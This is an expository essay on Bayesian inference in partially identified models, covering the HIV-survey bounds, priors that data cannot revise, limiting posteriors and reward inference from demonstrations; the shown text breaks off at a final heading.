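# Bayesian inference in partially identified models and priors that data never overrule

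## Identification, posteriors and reward inference in brief

In Bayesian inference, an analyst describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and revises it as data arrive. In most textbook problems, the starting distribution stops mattering after enough data, so two analysts who begin far apart end up close together. This fails in a partially identified model, where different values of the unknown quantity predict exactly the same data. More observations of the same kind narrow the answer to a set of values but cannot narrow it further. The problem arises in surveys with missing answers, estimates of causal effects without random assignment, economic models of auctions and games, and attempts to work out from people's behaviour what they want.

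Economists have long studied partial identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the idea of reporting bounds instead of a single number to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the variables are measured with error. She dates the systematic research programme to Charles Manski's papers from 1989 onwards. The Bayesian literature is smaller but active. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) develops Bayesian methods for outcomes that take only a few values, such as a choice among a handful of options.

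### A survey with 36 missing results

Gustafson (2020) uses an HIV surveillance study as the motivating example in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*. The researchers took blood from 787 people to estimate the prevalence of HIV, the share of the population that carries the virus. The results were negative for 699 people, positive for 52 and missing for 36.

Each person in the population falls into one of four groups, and the model has one probability for each.

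| | HIV negative | HIV positive | People in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result observed | p₁₀ (699 people) | p₁₁ (52 people) | 751 |
| Result missing | p₀₀ (number unknown) | p₀₁ (number unknown) | 36 |

The four probabilities make up the structural parameter θ, the description of the world that the analyst wants. Prevalence, p₁₁ + p₀₁, is a function of θ.

The likelihood of θ is the probability of the observed data given θ. Up to a constant, it is p₁₀⁶⁹⁹ · p₁₁⁵² · (p₀₀ + p₀₁)³⁶. The two probabilities in the bottom row enter only through their sum, so the likelihood stays the same if some probability shifts from p₀₀ to p₀₁, meaning that more of the missing people are infected. The same would be true for any other counts from the survey.

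So the distribution of the data depends only on p₁₀, p₁₁ and the total probability of a missing result, which together form the reduced-form parameter, φ. This parameter is a function of θ, and it is all that an unlimited amount of such data could reveal. Two values of θ with the same φ imply the same probability distribution for the data, which is how Florens and Simoni (2021) define observational equivalence in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Observational equivalence sorts all possible values of θ into groups, and the data can favour one group over another but can't distinguish between members of the same group.

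Without assumptions about the 36 people with missing results, the data only bound prevalence. Prevalence in the sample is 52/787, or 6.6%, if none of them carries the virus, and 88/787, or 11.2%, if all of them do. Every whole number of infected people in between is also possible. Similarly, prevalence in the population can lie anywhere from p₁₁ to p₁₁ plus the probability of a missing result. This interval is the identified set, the set of all values of the parameter of interest that are compatible with a given φ.

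Molinari proves the general version for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. The lower bound is the average outcome when every missing value is replaced by the minimum, and the upper bound is the average when every missing value is replaced by the maximum. She calls these the worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about why the data are missing. Nobody can tighten them without further assumptions, because some distribution of the missing outcomes attains each bound.

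A larger survey with the same rate of missing results would not narrow the gap. If the researchers had tested 78,700 people and found the same proportions, the standard error of the lower end would drop from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.09. They would know both ends very precisely, but the ends would still be 6.6% and 11.2%, 4.6 points apart. Molinari distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from an identification problem, which improves only if someone collects a different and better type of data. Here that means tracking down the people whose results are missing. Finding the results of 18 of the 36 would halve the gap.

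### Point identified, partially identified, nonidentified

How much the analyst can learn from the data depends on the quantity. The probability of an observed positive result, p₁₁, is point identified, since φ determines its value. Prevalence is partially identified because its identified set contains more than one value but excludes some that were possible beforehand, such as 2% or 40%. The share of infected people among those with missing results, which Gustafson writes as s, is nonidentified. The survey rules out no value of s, because every value from 0 to 1 fits any φ equally well.

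These definitions follow Lewbel's (2018) *The Identification Zoo*, a survey that counts more than two dozen meanings of "identification" in econometrics. They differ only in classification, since Lewbel treats point identification as the special case in which the identified set has a single element. His example shows that partial identification can arise without missing answers. Suppose every household reports what share of its budget it spends on food, and the average is β. The average share spent on clothing must then lie between 0 and 1 − β, but the data do not narrow it further because they do not cover clothing.

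Bayesians have used "identified" more loosely. Gelman (2014), in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, began from the proposal that a Bayesian model is identified whenever its posterior is proper, meaning that the total probability is finite and so the distribution exists. But he noted a problem when a parameter between 0 and 1 has a proper prior and the data carry no information about it. The posterior is then identical to the prior, and therefore proper, yet he wrote that the parameter "sounds nonidentified to me". In the comments, Radford Neal asked what was wrong with the usual definition, under which a model is non-identifiable if and only if two distinct parameter values produce the same distribution for the data. Lewbel records another usage, in which a parameter is "Bayes identified" if the data change its distribution in any way. HIV prevalence would be identified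 in this sense, although no survey with missing results can determine it exactly.

Neal's version of identification is the one to use when asking what can be learned from data, because it involves only the likelihood and so gives the same answer under any prior. Florens and Simoni credit Joseph Kadane with observing in 1974 that identification is the same property for Bayesians and non-Bayesians.

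### What a Bayesian does with the survey

The prior is the analyst's probability distribution over θ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule reweights the prior in proportion to the likelihood to produce the posterior, the analyst's distribution after seeing the data. This procedure does not require identification. Florens and Simoni recount Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that non-identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior always leads to a well-defined posterior. Lindley was right that the posterior exists, but the survey already gives reason to worry that readers will misinterpret it.

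Gustafson analyses the data twice. In the first analysis, he makes no assumption about the 36 people with missing results and gives the four probabilities a uniform prior, which treats every combination of them as equally likely. The posterior mean for prevalence is 9.1%. In the second, he assumes that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to whether the person is infected, and gives prevalence itself a uniform prior. The posterior mean is then 7.0%. Both analyses use the same blood tests, and the 2-point difference comes almost entirely from how he treats the missing results.

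Gustafson describes the prior in the first analysis as weakly informative, but it contains a strong, unintended assumption about the people with missing results. A uniform prior on the four probabilities implies a uniform prior on s, and hence an expectation that half of these people are infected, compared with 7% of the people with known results. Gustafson notes that s keeps its uniform distribution for any dataset, so the survey can't correct this expectation.

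Assuming that results are missing at random makes the posterior for prevalence converge to a single value as the sample grows. This assumption cannot be checked with the survey's own data, and it would be false if, for instance, people who suspect they are infected tend to avoid the test. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and uncertainty regions as inferential tools in a sensitivity analysis*, point out that most standard estimates depend heavily on untestable assumptions of this kind once data are missing. Statistics Views' *HIV estimation using population-based surveys with non-response* (2024) summarises a study that used simulations and household surveys from Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. The study found that filling in missing results as if they were missing at random can bias the estimate even when the departure from randomness is slight.

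Analysts usually summarize a posterior with a range of values. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence set, its frequentist counterpart, comes from a procedure that covers the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. For a point-identified parameter in a well-behaved model, the two sets nearly coincide in large samples, and people often read one as if it were the other. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that the two sets differ even in large samples when the parameter is partially identified.

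### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The unknown quantity can also be a goal. For example, someone might watch a courier cross a city each day and want to infer what the courier cares about, such as speed, safety or a pleasant street. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the courier is), a set of actions (which way to turn), and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for each state and action. A reward function, r, assigns each action in each state a number that measures how good that step is for the person acting.

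A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Going from a known reward to a good policy is the business of reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from demonstrations, which are records of the states someone was in and the actions they took, and looks for the reward behind them. For this it needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. People make mistakes, so the assumption is rarely that they always pick the best action. A common choice is the soft-optimal demonstrator, who takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

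P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s, meaning the expected discounted reward from taking it and then carrying on. The number α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. Suppose there are two actions and one is worth 1 unit more than the other. With α = 1 the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time, and with α = 5 more than 99% of the time.

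Variants of this model differ in what "carrying on" means. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) compute Q as if the demonstrator acted optimally from the next step on. In other variants, the demonstrator keeps choosing in the same noisy way.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Bajgar and colleagues credit to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007), treats the reward function as the unknown parameter. The analyst puts a prior on reward functions. A reward function's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrator's action at each step, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

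In the survey's terms, the reward function is the structural parameter θ, and the choice probabilities it implies are the reduced-form parameter φ. Many rewards share the same φ. If the task has no end date, adding 10 to the reward of every action in every state raises all the long-run values by the same amount, which cancels out of the formula above, so the courier behaves exactly as before. This is harmless because few people care about the constant, but rewards can differ in other ways and still predict the same behaviour.

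Researchers know that demonstrations underdetermine the reward. Some methods add a criterion to select one reward from the many that fit. Bajgar and colleagues present the Bayesian approach as the alternative, because it keeps the whole distribution over rewards, accounts for the underdetermination, and provides "principled uncertainty estimates" for later tasks such as designing safe policies. They propose a way to compute the posterior with less computation. The original algorithm solves a full planning problem for every candidate reward, perhaps thousands of times, whereas theirs proposes long-run values and calculates the reward from them, which is much easier. A better algorithm of this sort approximates the posterior more accurately, but it doesn't change how much of that posterior came from the demonstrations and how much from the prior.

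Whether the uncertainty estimates can be called principled depends on how much of them comes from the demonstrations and how much from the prior. A posterior may strongly favour one reward over another because the demonstrations are evidence against the second, or because the analyst found the second less plausible from the start and no demonstration could have changed that. A plot of the posterior doesn't distinguish these cases, just as Gustafson's 9.1% looks the same as a figure that blood tests alone could support. When many parameter values fit the data equally well, what does the posterior over them represent?

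## Why data cannot revise the conditional prior

When several parameter values fit the data equally well, the posterior over them is the prior multiplied by a common factor. The data determine that factor but do not change the relative probabilities of the values. The proof uses only Bayes' rule and the definition of the reduced-form parameter.

### The updating formula

Let y be the data, p(y | θ) the likelihood and π the prior. The likelihood depends on θ only through φ = g(θ), so it equals p̂(y | φ) for some function p̂. We first assume that θ has finitely many possible values. Then π(φ) is the total prior probability of the values of θ with g(θ) = φ, and the conditional prior is π(θ | φ) = π(θ) / π(φ) for those values.

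Bayes' rule for θ is

π(θ | y) = p(y | θ) π(θ) / p(y).

Now replace p(y | θ) with p̂(y | φ), and π(θ) with π(φ) π(θ | φ):

π(θ | y) = [p̂(y | φ) π(φ) / p(y)] × π(θ | φ).

The expression in brackets is Bayes' rule for φ, so

π(θ | y) = π(φ | y) × π(θ | φ).

The data enter only the first factor. Dividing both sides by π(φ | y) gives π(θ | φ, y) = π(θ | φ), so someone who already knew φ would learn nothing more about θ from the data.

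With continuous parameters, the sums become integrals. The posterior probability that θ lies in a set A is

P(θ ∈ A | y) = ∫ P(θ ∈ A | φ) dπ(φ | y).

The posterior is an average of conditional priors, weighted by the posterior of φ. More data change the weights but not the conditional priors. In *Robust Bayesian inference for set-identified models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) therefore call the prior on φ revisable and the conditional prior unrevisable.

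The search for a missing plane illustrates the formula. Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves published the example in 2013, and San Martín (2018) analyzes it in detail through a classroom dialogue in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*. Suppose the plane has crashed in one of three regions, with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it is in region 1, a search there has an 80% chance of finding it.

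| Region | Prior | After one failed search of region 1 | After endless failed searches of region 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 40% |

A search of region 1 is certain to fail if the plane is in region 2 or region 3, so those two regions are observationally equivalent and the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. The failed searches double the probability of region 2 even if the plane is in region 3. Searching region 2 would correct this, but it would provide a different kind of data.

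Wechsler and colleagues concluded that even a nonidentifiable model can bring information about the parameters of interest. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, take the opposite view, that only the identified parameter is ever updated. Their argument applies the updating formula to averages. Let c be any function of θ, and let m(φ) = E(c | φ) be its prior mean given φ. Then

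E(c | y) = E[E(c | φ, y) | y] = E[m(φ) | y].

So the posterior mean of c estimates m(φ), and the function m comes entirely from the prior. In the plane example, the posterior probability of region 2 is always 60% of the posterior probability that the plane is outside region 1.

The two camps agree on every number in the table. A failed search is a reason to pay more attention to region 2, but only because it makes region 1 less likely. San Martín and González recommend merging observationally equivalent values instead of calculating separate probabilities for them. That seems too strict here. If the 3-to-2 odds come from the last radar contact, the rescuers should use them to decide where to look next. Merging makes more sense when nobody can say where the odds came from.

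### No Bayesian free lunch

*How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* describes the long debate before statisticians agreed on what identification means for a Bayesian. At first they disagreed on whether it concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. In 1971, Lindley remarked in passing that unidentifiability causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian. San Martín reads this as a point about inference that leaves open what an unidentified parameter means.

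San Martín and González quote a 2000 paper in which Eberly and Carlin argue that identifiability is "in some sense" a non-issue, because proper priors give proper posteriors and hence "every parameter can be well estimated". The plane example shows the problem with this argument. The posterior is proper after any number of searches of region 1, but those searches don't help determine whether the plane is in region 2 or region 3.

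The parts of the proof date mostly from the 1970s. Giacomini and Kitagawa trace the definition of observational equivalence to Rothenberg in 1971 and to Drèze and Kadane in 1974. Moon and Schorfheide credit Kadane with the main step, doing all the updating on φ and then attaching the conditional prior of θ. In 1979 Philip Dawid developed conditional independence as a subject with its own rules. His 1980 paper *Conditional Independence for Statistical Operations* applied a general version of it to parameter identification, among other topics.

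In Dawid's notation the result is θ ⊥ Y | φ, meaning that θ and the data Y are independent given φ. φ fixes the distribution of the data, so θ does not help to predict them once φ is known. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the data also provide no further information about θ once φ is known.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" in analysing a nonidentified model, because the data are uninformative about some quantities. The marginal posterior of each such quantity is identical to its marginal prior. (A marginal distribution is the distribution of one quantity, averaged over all the others.) In the HIV survey, the infection rate among people with missing results was such a quantity.

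When the conditional prior is continuous, it is easy to construct a quantity that data cannot inform us about. One example is the percentile rank of a component of θ that φ does not determine, computed within the conditional prior for the true φ. This rank is uniform between 0 and 100 whatever φ is, so learning φ reveals nothing about it, and neither does any amount of data.

San Martín and González give a medical example of how the price can go unnoticed. A diagnostic test has an unknown sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and an unknown specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative), and no better test is available for comparison. The data then identify only the share of people who test positive, which is

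sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Suppose 20% of people test positive. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, prevalence is 12.5%. If specificity is 95% and sensitivity is still 90%, prevalence is 17.6%. With proper priors on all three unknowns, software will report a posterior mean for prevalence, which a reader could easily mistake for a measurement. San Martín and González want analysts to warn readers in such cases that the data have updated only the identified parameter.

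### How an unidentified parameter can still move

Poirier showed that some quantities in an unidentified model have the same marginal distribution before and after the data, but these need not be the ones an analyst cares about. The distribution of an unidentified parameter often changes a great deal when data arrive, so the data can appear to have measured it.

Suppose each observation is normal with mean a + b and variance 1. The structural parameter is the pair (a, b), and the reduced-form parameter is the sum a + b. The priors on a and b are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the posteriors when the sample mean is 3. N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

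| Observations | a + b | a | a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | N(0, 2) | N(0, 1) | N(0, 2) |
| 1 | N(2, 0.67) | N(1, 0.67) | N(0, 2) |
| 10 | N(2.86, 0.10) | N(1.43, 0.52) | N(0, 2) |
| Unlimited | exactly 3 | N(1.5, 0.5) | N(0, 2) |

The mean of a rises from 0 to 1.5 and its variance halves. Most of this change happens within the first ten observations, and later data have almost no effect. The distribution of a − b remains the same as its prior at every sample size.

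The pair a = 10, b = −7 fits the data exactly as well as a = b = 1.5, but the final posterior puts a = 10 twelve standard deviations from the mean. This is because the prior made large values of opposite sign very improbable. The data restricted a and b to the line a + b = 3 but did not change the relative probabilities along it.

For general prior variances A for a and B for b, the standard formula for one normal variable given another is

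a | (a + b = φ) ~ N(φA/(A + B), AB/(A + B)).

The posterior means split the sum between a and b in proportion to their prior variances. With variances 1 and 4, a gets a fifth of the total, and its posterior is N(0.6, 0.8). With equal variances the data would not change the distribution of a − b, but here it moves from N(0, 5) to N(−1.8, 3.2), while 4a − b stays at N(0, 20). In general, if a and b have prior variances A and B, the data do not change the distribution of Ba − Ab, because it is uncorrelated with the sum under the prior.

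Movement in a quantity's marginal distribution is therefore a poor guide to whether the data can identify it. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, explains the movement by splitting the parameters into φ and a remainder, ψ. The conditional distribution of ψ given φ stays the same as in the prior at every sample size. But a sensible prior on the original parameters often makes ψ depend on φ, so learning φ changes the marginal distribution of ψ. Here a is correlated with a + b under the prior because it is part of the sum.

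Sometimes the model itself makes φ and ψ dependent. If φ limits the range of ψ, as when the observed results put bounds on HIV prevalence, no prior that respects the model can make the two independent unless it concentrates on values where the range stays the same. Gustafson reports that in the models he had studied, the posterior with unlimited data was often narrower than one might expect from a nonidentified model. This may be due partly to the limited range and partly to the shape of the prior, and the width alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

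### Flat priors and the choice of parameters

An analyst worried about the prior might try a flat one, which gives every value the same density. A flat prior on an unbounded parameter is improper because its total probability is infinite. This is usually harmless for a point-identified parameter. For example, if the data identified *a* by itself, a flat prior on *a* would give a proper normal posterior centered on the sample mean.

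With flat priors on both a and b, the posterior density after n observations with sample mean ȳ is proportional to

exp(−n(ȳ − a − b)² / 2).

The likelihood is constant along every line on which a + b is constant. These lines are infinitely long, so under a flat prior the integral is infinite and there is no posterior distribution. Models with such a ridge in the likelihood, and nothing else to constrain the parameters, prompted the discussion in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*. Poirier notes that improper priors can lead to improper posteriors in nonidentified models, and Gelfand and Sahu (1999) examine this connection for a large family of regression models in *Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models*.

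Very wide proper priors avoid the infinity, but they still determine how the sum is split between a and b. With a prior variance of one million for both a and b, unlimited data showing a sum of 3 leave a at N(1.5, 500,000). With variances of one million for a and four million for b, a ends as N(0.6, 800,000). Both priors look almost flat, but the posterior means differ because the split depends on the ratio of the prior variances. San Martín and González summarise Gelfand and Sahu's view as a dilemma in which priors close to improper give ill-behaved posteriors, while priors that are too informative dominate the inference.

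Making only one prior flat has a different effect. Let a keep its N(0, 1) prior and let b be flat. For each value of a, integrating the likelihood over b gives

∫ exp(−n(ȳ − a − b)² / 2) db = √(2π/n),

which does not involve a. The posterior is proper, and a keeps its prior exactly, whatever the data are. With unlimited data and a sum of 3, b ends as N(3, 1). The analyst may have chosen the flat prior to avoid taking a position on b, but the result attributes the whole of the sum to b on average.

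A prior that is flat in one parametrisation is not flat in another. R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors in 1922, as John Aldrich recounts, because assuming a uniform prior for a different parametrisation would change the inference. The change usually fades as data accumulate if the parameter is point identified, but in an unidentified direction it remains however large the sample.

A machine has two parts and stops when either one fails. Its log records when it stopped but not which part failed. If each part fails at a constant rate, the log identifies only the sum of the two rates. Suppose that sum is 1 failure a year. One analyst gives each rate a uniform prior between 0.05 and 1 a year. Another gives each part's average lifetime a uniform prior between 1 and 20 years, which covers the same range of rates. But a uniform prior on lifetime gives a rate λ a density proportional to 1/λ²,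 which favours low rates and therefore, with the sum fixed, uneven splits between the two parts.

The analyst who used rates puts the probability that one part causes more than 80% of the stops at 33%, and the analyst who used lifetimes puts it at 74%. A longer log would not reduce this difference, but a log that recorded which part failed would.

The conditional prior can also depend on how the limit that defines it is taken. Under a continuous prior, the event a + b = 3 has probability zero, so it is impossible to condition on it by dividing by its probability. The natural alternative is to condition on a + b being within ε of 3 and let ε shrink to zero. With prior variances of 1 and 1, that gives N(1.5, 0.5) for a. But the equation (3 − b)/a = 1 describes the same line, apart from the point where a = 0. Conditioning on that ratio being within ε of 1 selects a wedge that gets wider as a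 moves away from zero. The limiting density then has an extra factor of |a|, and the mean of a is about 1.8 instead of 1.5.

This is the Borel paradox: conditioning on an event of probability zero gives different answers depending on how the event is approached as a limit. In a partially identified model, the likelihood determines which answer is right. The data in the example give information about the sum, so they narrow the posterior to a strip of even width around the line, and the right answer is 1.5. Giacomini and Kitagawa avoid the paradox by defining the conditional prior for all values of φ at once, so that averaging it over the prior on φ gives back the prior on θ. This determines the conditional prior except on a set of φ values with prior probability zero. Relabelling φ, for instance by using the cube of the sum, does not change the conditional prior.

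### Claims that data can inform nonidentified parameters

Florens and Simoni prove that the conditional prior and the conditional posterior are the same. They also write that a prior can make a nonidentified parameter identified, and that data can inform a parameter that isn't identified. These statements don't contradict each other, because Florens and Simoni use "identified" in different senses.

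Florens and Simoni's Bayesian definition of identification ignores any set of parameter values with prior probability zero. A prior can therefore create identification by excluding values. If the prior on a and b allows only pairs with a = b, learning that their sum is 3 shows that a is 1.5. The conditional prior given the sum is then a single point, which leaves nothing to revise. They call this identification artificial.

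A prior that strongly favours one value doesn't make a parameter identified. In San Martín and González's example, the observations are normal with mean |a|, so they can't determine the sign of a. If a has the prior N(1, 1), it is positive with probability 84%. If unlimited data then show that |a| = 2, that probability rises to 98%, because the prior favours +2 over −2 by about 55 to 1. Once |a| is known, the observations provide no further evidence about the sign, so if a is really −2, the posterior will still give the wrong sign a probability of 98%. Only a prior that rules out one sign completely makes a identified, and San Martín and González call such restrictions dogmatic.

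Florens and Simoni's more interesting cases do not require this exclusion. For example, a study might collect test scores from a growing number of schools. School i has a true average βᵢ, and under the prior each βᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean γ and known variance. Given the true averages, the scores do not depend on γ, so γ is nonidentified in the usual sense. But with infinitely many schools, the mean of the βᵢ equals γ with probability one, so the identified parameter, the full list of true school averages, determines γ.

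The updating formula still holds here. The conditional prior of γ given the list is a single point, even though the prior on γ alone could be arbitrarily wide. The analyst can't check the assumed link between γ and the schools against the data. If the prior had centred the βᵢ on 2γ, the same scores would have given half the value for γ, and the fit would have been just as good. Florens and Simoni acknowledge that the result depends crucially on the prior for the βᵢ given γ. They also point out that a non-Bayesian would count this distribution as part of the process that generates the data. On that reading γ is an identified parameter, so part of the disagreement is about which assumptions belong to the model and which to the prior.

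With a single school, the posterior for γ no longer converges to a single value. Suppose γ has the prior N(0, 1), β has the prior N(γ, 1) given γ, and unlimited scores show that β = 3. The posterior for γ is then N(1.5, 0.5), as in the earlier example with γ as a and β − γ as b. Florens and Simoni say that γ is identified in the marginal model, because the likelihood depends on γ after averaging over β using its prior given γ, but they note that the data still do not determine γ exactly. The updating formula implies the same result as their theorem, which states that the posterior mean of a quantity converges to its conditional prior mean given the identified parameter, here 1.5.

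Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, go further, writing that when an analyst averages over the posterior of φ, the prior information on the partially identified parameter is "completely revised by the data". Taken literally, this conflicts with the updating formula, which they state themselves a few pages later. They also say that the shape of the posterior still relies on the prior even in large samples, while the data revise the range of possible values. The charitable reading is that the data change the marginal distribution of θ, as they changed the distribution of a, but "completely" overstates that change.

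Liao and Simoni's missing-data example, in which some patients' treatment outcomes are unrecorded, has the same structure as the HIV survey. They suggest a uniform prior on the success rate among these patients when nothing is known about it, and say that this reduces to Manski's worst-case bounds. The uniform prior does give the same interval, but it also puts a probability of one half on the interval's lower half, whereas Manski's bounds assign no probabilities within the interval.

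## What the posterior becomes with unlimited data

Suppose the HIV survey grew without bound and the proportions of negative, positive and missing results stayed the same. Under the uniform prior on the four probabilities, the posterior for prevalence would become uniform between 6.6% and 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The standard deviation with the actual 787 people is 1.7 points, so an unlimited sample would reduce it by less than a quarter.

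This uniform distribution is the limiting posterior. In general, the posterior of φ concentrates on the true value φ₀ as the sample grows, and by the updating formula θ keeps its conditional prior at that value:

limiting posterior of θ = π(θ | φ₀).

According to *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015), the width of the posterior typically stops shrinking as the number of observations n grows, instead of falling in proportion to 1/√n.

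### How fast the posterior approaches its limit

Moon and Schorfheide (2012) work through a simple case in the *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. The observations are normal with mean φ and variance 1, and the analyst knows only that θ lies between φ and φ + λ, where λ is a known length. The conditional prior of θ is uniform on that interval, and the prior on φ is flat. If φ̂ is the sample mean and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the posterior density is

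p(θ | y) = (1/λ) [Φ(√n(θ − φ̂)) − Φ(√n(θ − φ̂ − λ))].

In a large sample, the posterior density is close to 1/λ inside the estimated interval from φ̂ to φ̂ + λ, half that at the two ends, and close to zero outside. The table shows the case λ = 1.

| Observations | Standard deviation of φ | Standard deviation of θ | Posterior probability that θ is outside the estimated interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
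| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.29 | 0% |

The probability outside the interval falls by a factor of ten when the sample grows by a factor of a hundred. Moon and Schorfheide proved in 2009 that this rate holds for a wide class of models. Let T be any set of values of θ, and let H(φ) be the conditional prior probability that θ is in T, given φ. Their theorem gives two approximations to the posterior probability of T. The first is the average of H over a normal distribution centred on φ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate of φ. The second is H(φ̂). Each has an error of at most M/√n for some constant M once the sample size n is large enough.

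Both approximations need φ to behave like the parameter of an ordinary, point-identified model:

- The estimate φ̂ converges to φ₀, and values of φ away from φ₀ fit clearly worse in large samples.
- φ₀ lies in the interior of a closed and bounded parameter space, and the log likelihood is smooth, with curvature that grows in proportion to n.
- The prior density of φ is bounded, and near φ₀ it is smooth and above zero.

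The simpler approximation, H(φ̂), also needs a Lipschitz condition on the conditional prior, meaning that a small change in φ changes H by at most a constant times the size of that change. The theorem in the 2012 published version covers all sets T at once. Under it, the total gap between the posterior density of θ and the conditional prior density at φ̂ converges to zero in probability.

### Where the smoothness condition fails

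In the example with normal observations, the Lipschitz constant is 1/λ, so the approximation H(φ̂) gets worse as the interval gets shorter. With λ = 0.01 and 100 observations, the approximation puts all of the probability inside the estimated interval, but the posterior puts only 4% there, because the uncertainty about φ is ten times the length of the interval. If λ is zero, θ is point identified, the condition fails, and the posterior is the usual normal distribution. Moon and Schorfheide show that the posterior is also approximately normal if the interval shrinks faster than 1/√n.

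An analyst should compare the length of the identified set with the standard errors of its endpoints before relying on the limiting posterior. In the HIV survey, the set is 4.6 points long and the standard error of its lower endpoint is about 0.9, so the limiting posterior is already a fair guide.

The length of the set is often unknown and might be zero. The true φ may then lie on the edge of its parameter space, a case the theorem excludes. Moon and Schorfheide handle it by cutting off the normal distribution at the edge before averaging.

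The condition can also fail when the parameter of interest is the whole vector. In the earlier example, the data identify only the sum φ = a + b. The conditional prior of the pair (a, b) given φ lies entirely on one line. A slightly different φ gives a parallel line that shares no points with the first, so the conditional prior of the pair does not change smoothly with φ. In any finite sample, the posterior gives the line a + b = φ̂ probability zero, while the conditional prior at φ̂ gives it probability one. This problem does not arise for a alone, because its conditional prior shifts gradually as φ changes.

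### Limits without a full likelihood

Moon and Schorfheide's theorem assumes a likelihood that depends on θ only through φ. Economists often prefer to assume less, for example only that certain averages satisfy inequalities. They can still build a quasi-posterior, which replaces the likelihood with a function that measures how well the observed averages fit. Jiang (2018) derives the limit of this quasi-posterior in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*.

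One of Jiang's examples is rounded data. Suppose a register records ages in completed years, and the average recorded age in a very large sample is 40. The true average age θ lies between 40 and 41. Jiang treats the difference between θ and the recorded average as a second unknown parameter, a bias between 0 and 1. The limiting posterior density of θ is proportional to the joint prior density at θ and a bias of θ − 40 when θ is between 40 and 41, and is zero elsewhere.

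If the prior on the bias is flat for every value of θ, the limiting posterior is the prior on θ restricted to the identified set. But an analyst who expects birthdays to be spread evenly over the year would put most of the prior near a bias of 0.5. The limiting posterior would then concentrate near 40.5.

Jiang proves convergence in total variation, which means that the largest disagreement about the probability of any set goes to zero. His main conditions are:

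- If the bias could take any value, averaging the quasi-likelihood over it would leave no information about θ.
- Given θ, the quasi-likelihood for the bias is approximately normal in large samples.
- The identified set has positive prior probability, and the prior does not pile up on its boundary.

These conditions also cover some regressions in which the outcome is known only to lie within a range. Such models may have no obvious φ that makes the data and θ conditionally independent. Jiang points out that the limit can replace lengthy simulation, and that combining several data sets amounts to intersecting their identified sets.

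In *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, Liao and Jiang (2010) showed that, for models defined by inequalities, the posterior density at any fixed distance outside the identified set falls to zero exponentially fast as the sample grows. If the set has an interior, the density inside the set stays above a positive constant. Liao and Jiang also warn that a flat prior on several parameters need not give a flat posterior for each one. Suppose we learn from the data only that two parameters are positive and sum to less than 1. The identified set is then a triangle, and a uniform distribution over it gives each parameter a 75% chance of being below one half.

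### How narrow the limit can be

Gustafson (2014), in *Research Interests*, suggests treating identification as a matter of degree and asking whether the limiting posterior is "usefully narrow or uselessly wide". Gustafson computed limiting posteriors for two models in 2009 and found both narrow and wide ones.

The first model describes two imperfect tests for a disease, applied in three populations. The tests may make correlated errors. The model has nine unknown parameters and the data supply nine independent proportions, but it is still not identified. Gustafson simulated 500 sets of true values, kept the 480 for which his algorithm was reliable, and computed the limiting posterior for each. With unlimited data, the 95% credible interval for a prevalence was 0.37 wide on average, compared with 0.95 under the prior. The average width for the sensitivities and specificities was about 0.16.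 The intervals for the correlation between the tests' errors shrank only to about half their prior width.

He also fitted the model to test results from 307 patients with coronary artery disease. Dividing all the counts by four hardly widened the posteriors, whereas in an identified model their widths would have roughly doubled.

The second model estimates the effect of an exposure on a disease when an unmeasured confounder influences both. It uses a third variable that affects the exposure but has no direct effect on the disease. The model has seven parameters but only six observable proportions. Even so, across 32 combinations of true values, the widest 95% interval for the effect was 0.04 on the log odds scale, or about 4% in the odds ratio, so the effect is identified for practical purposes.

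### Whether the shape is informative

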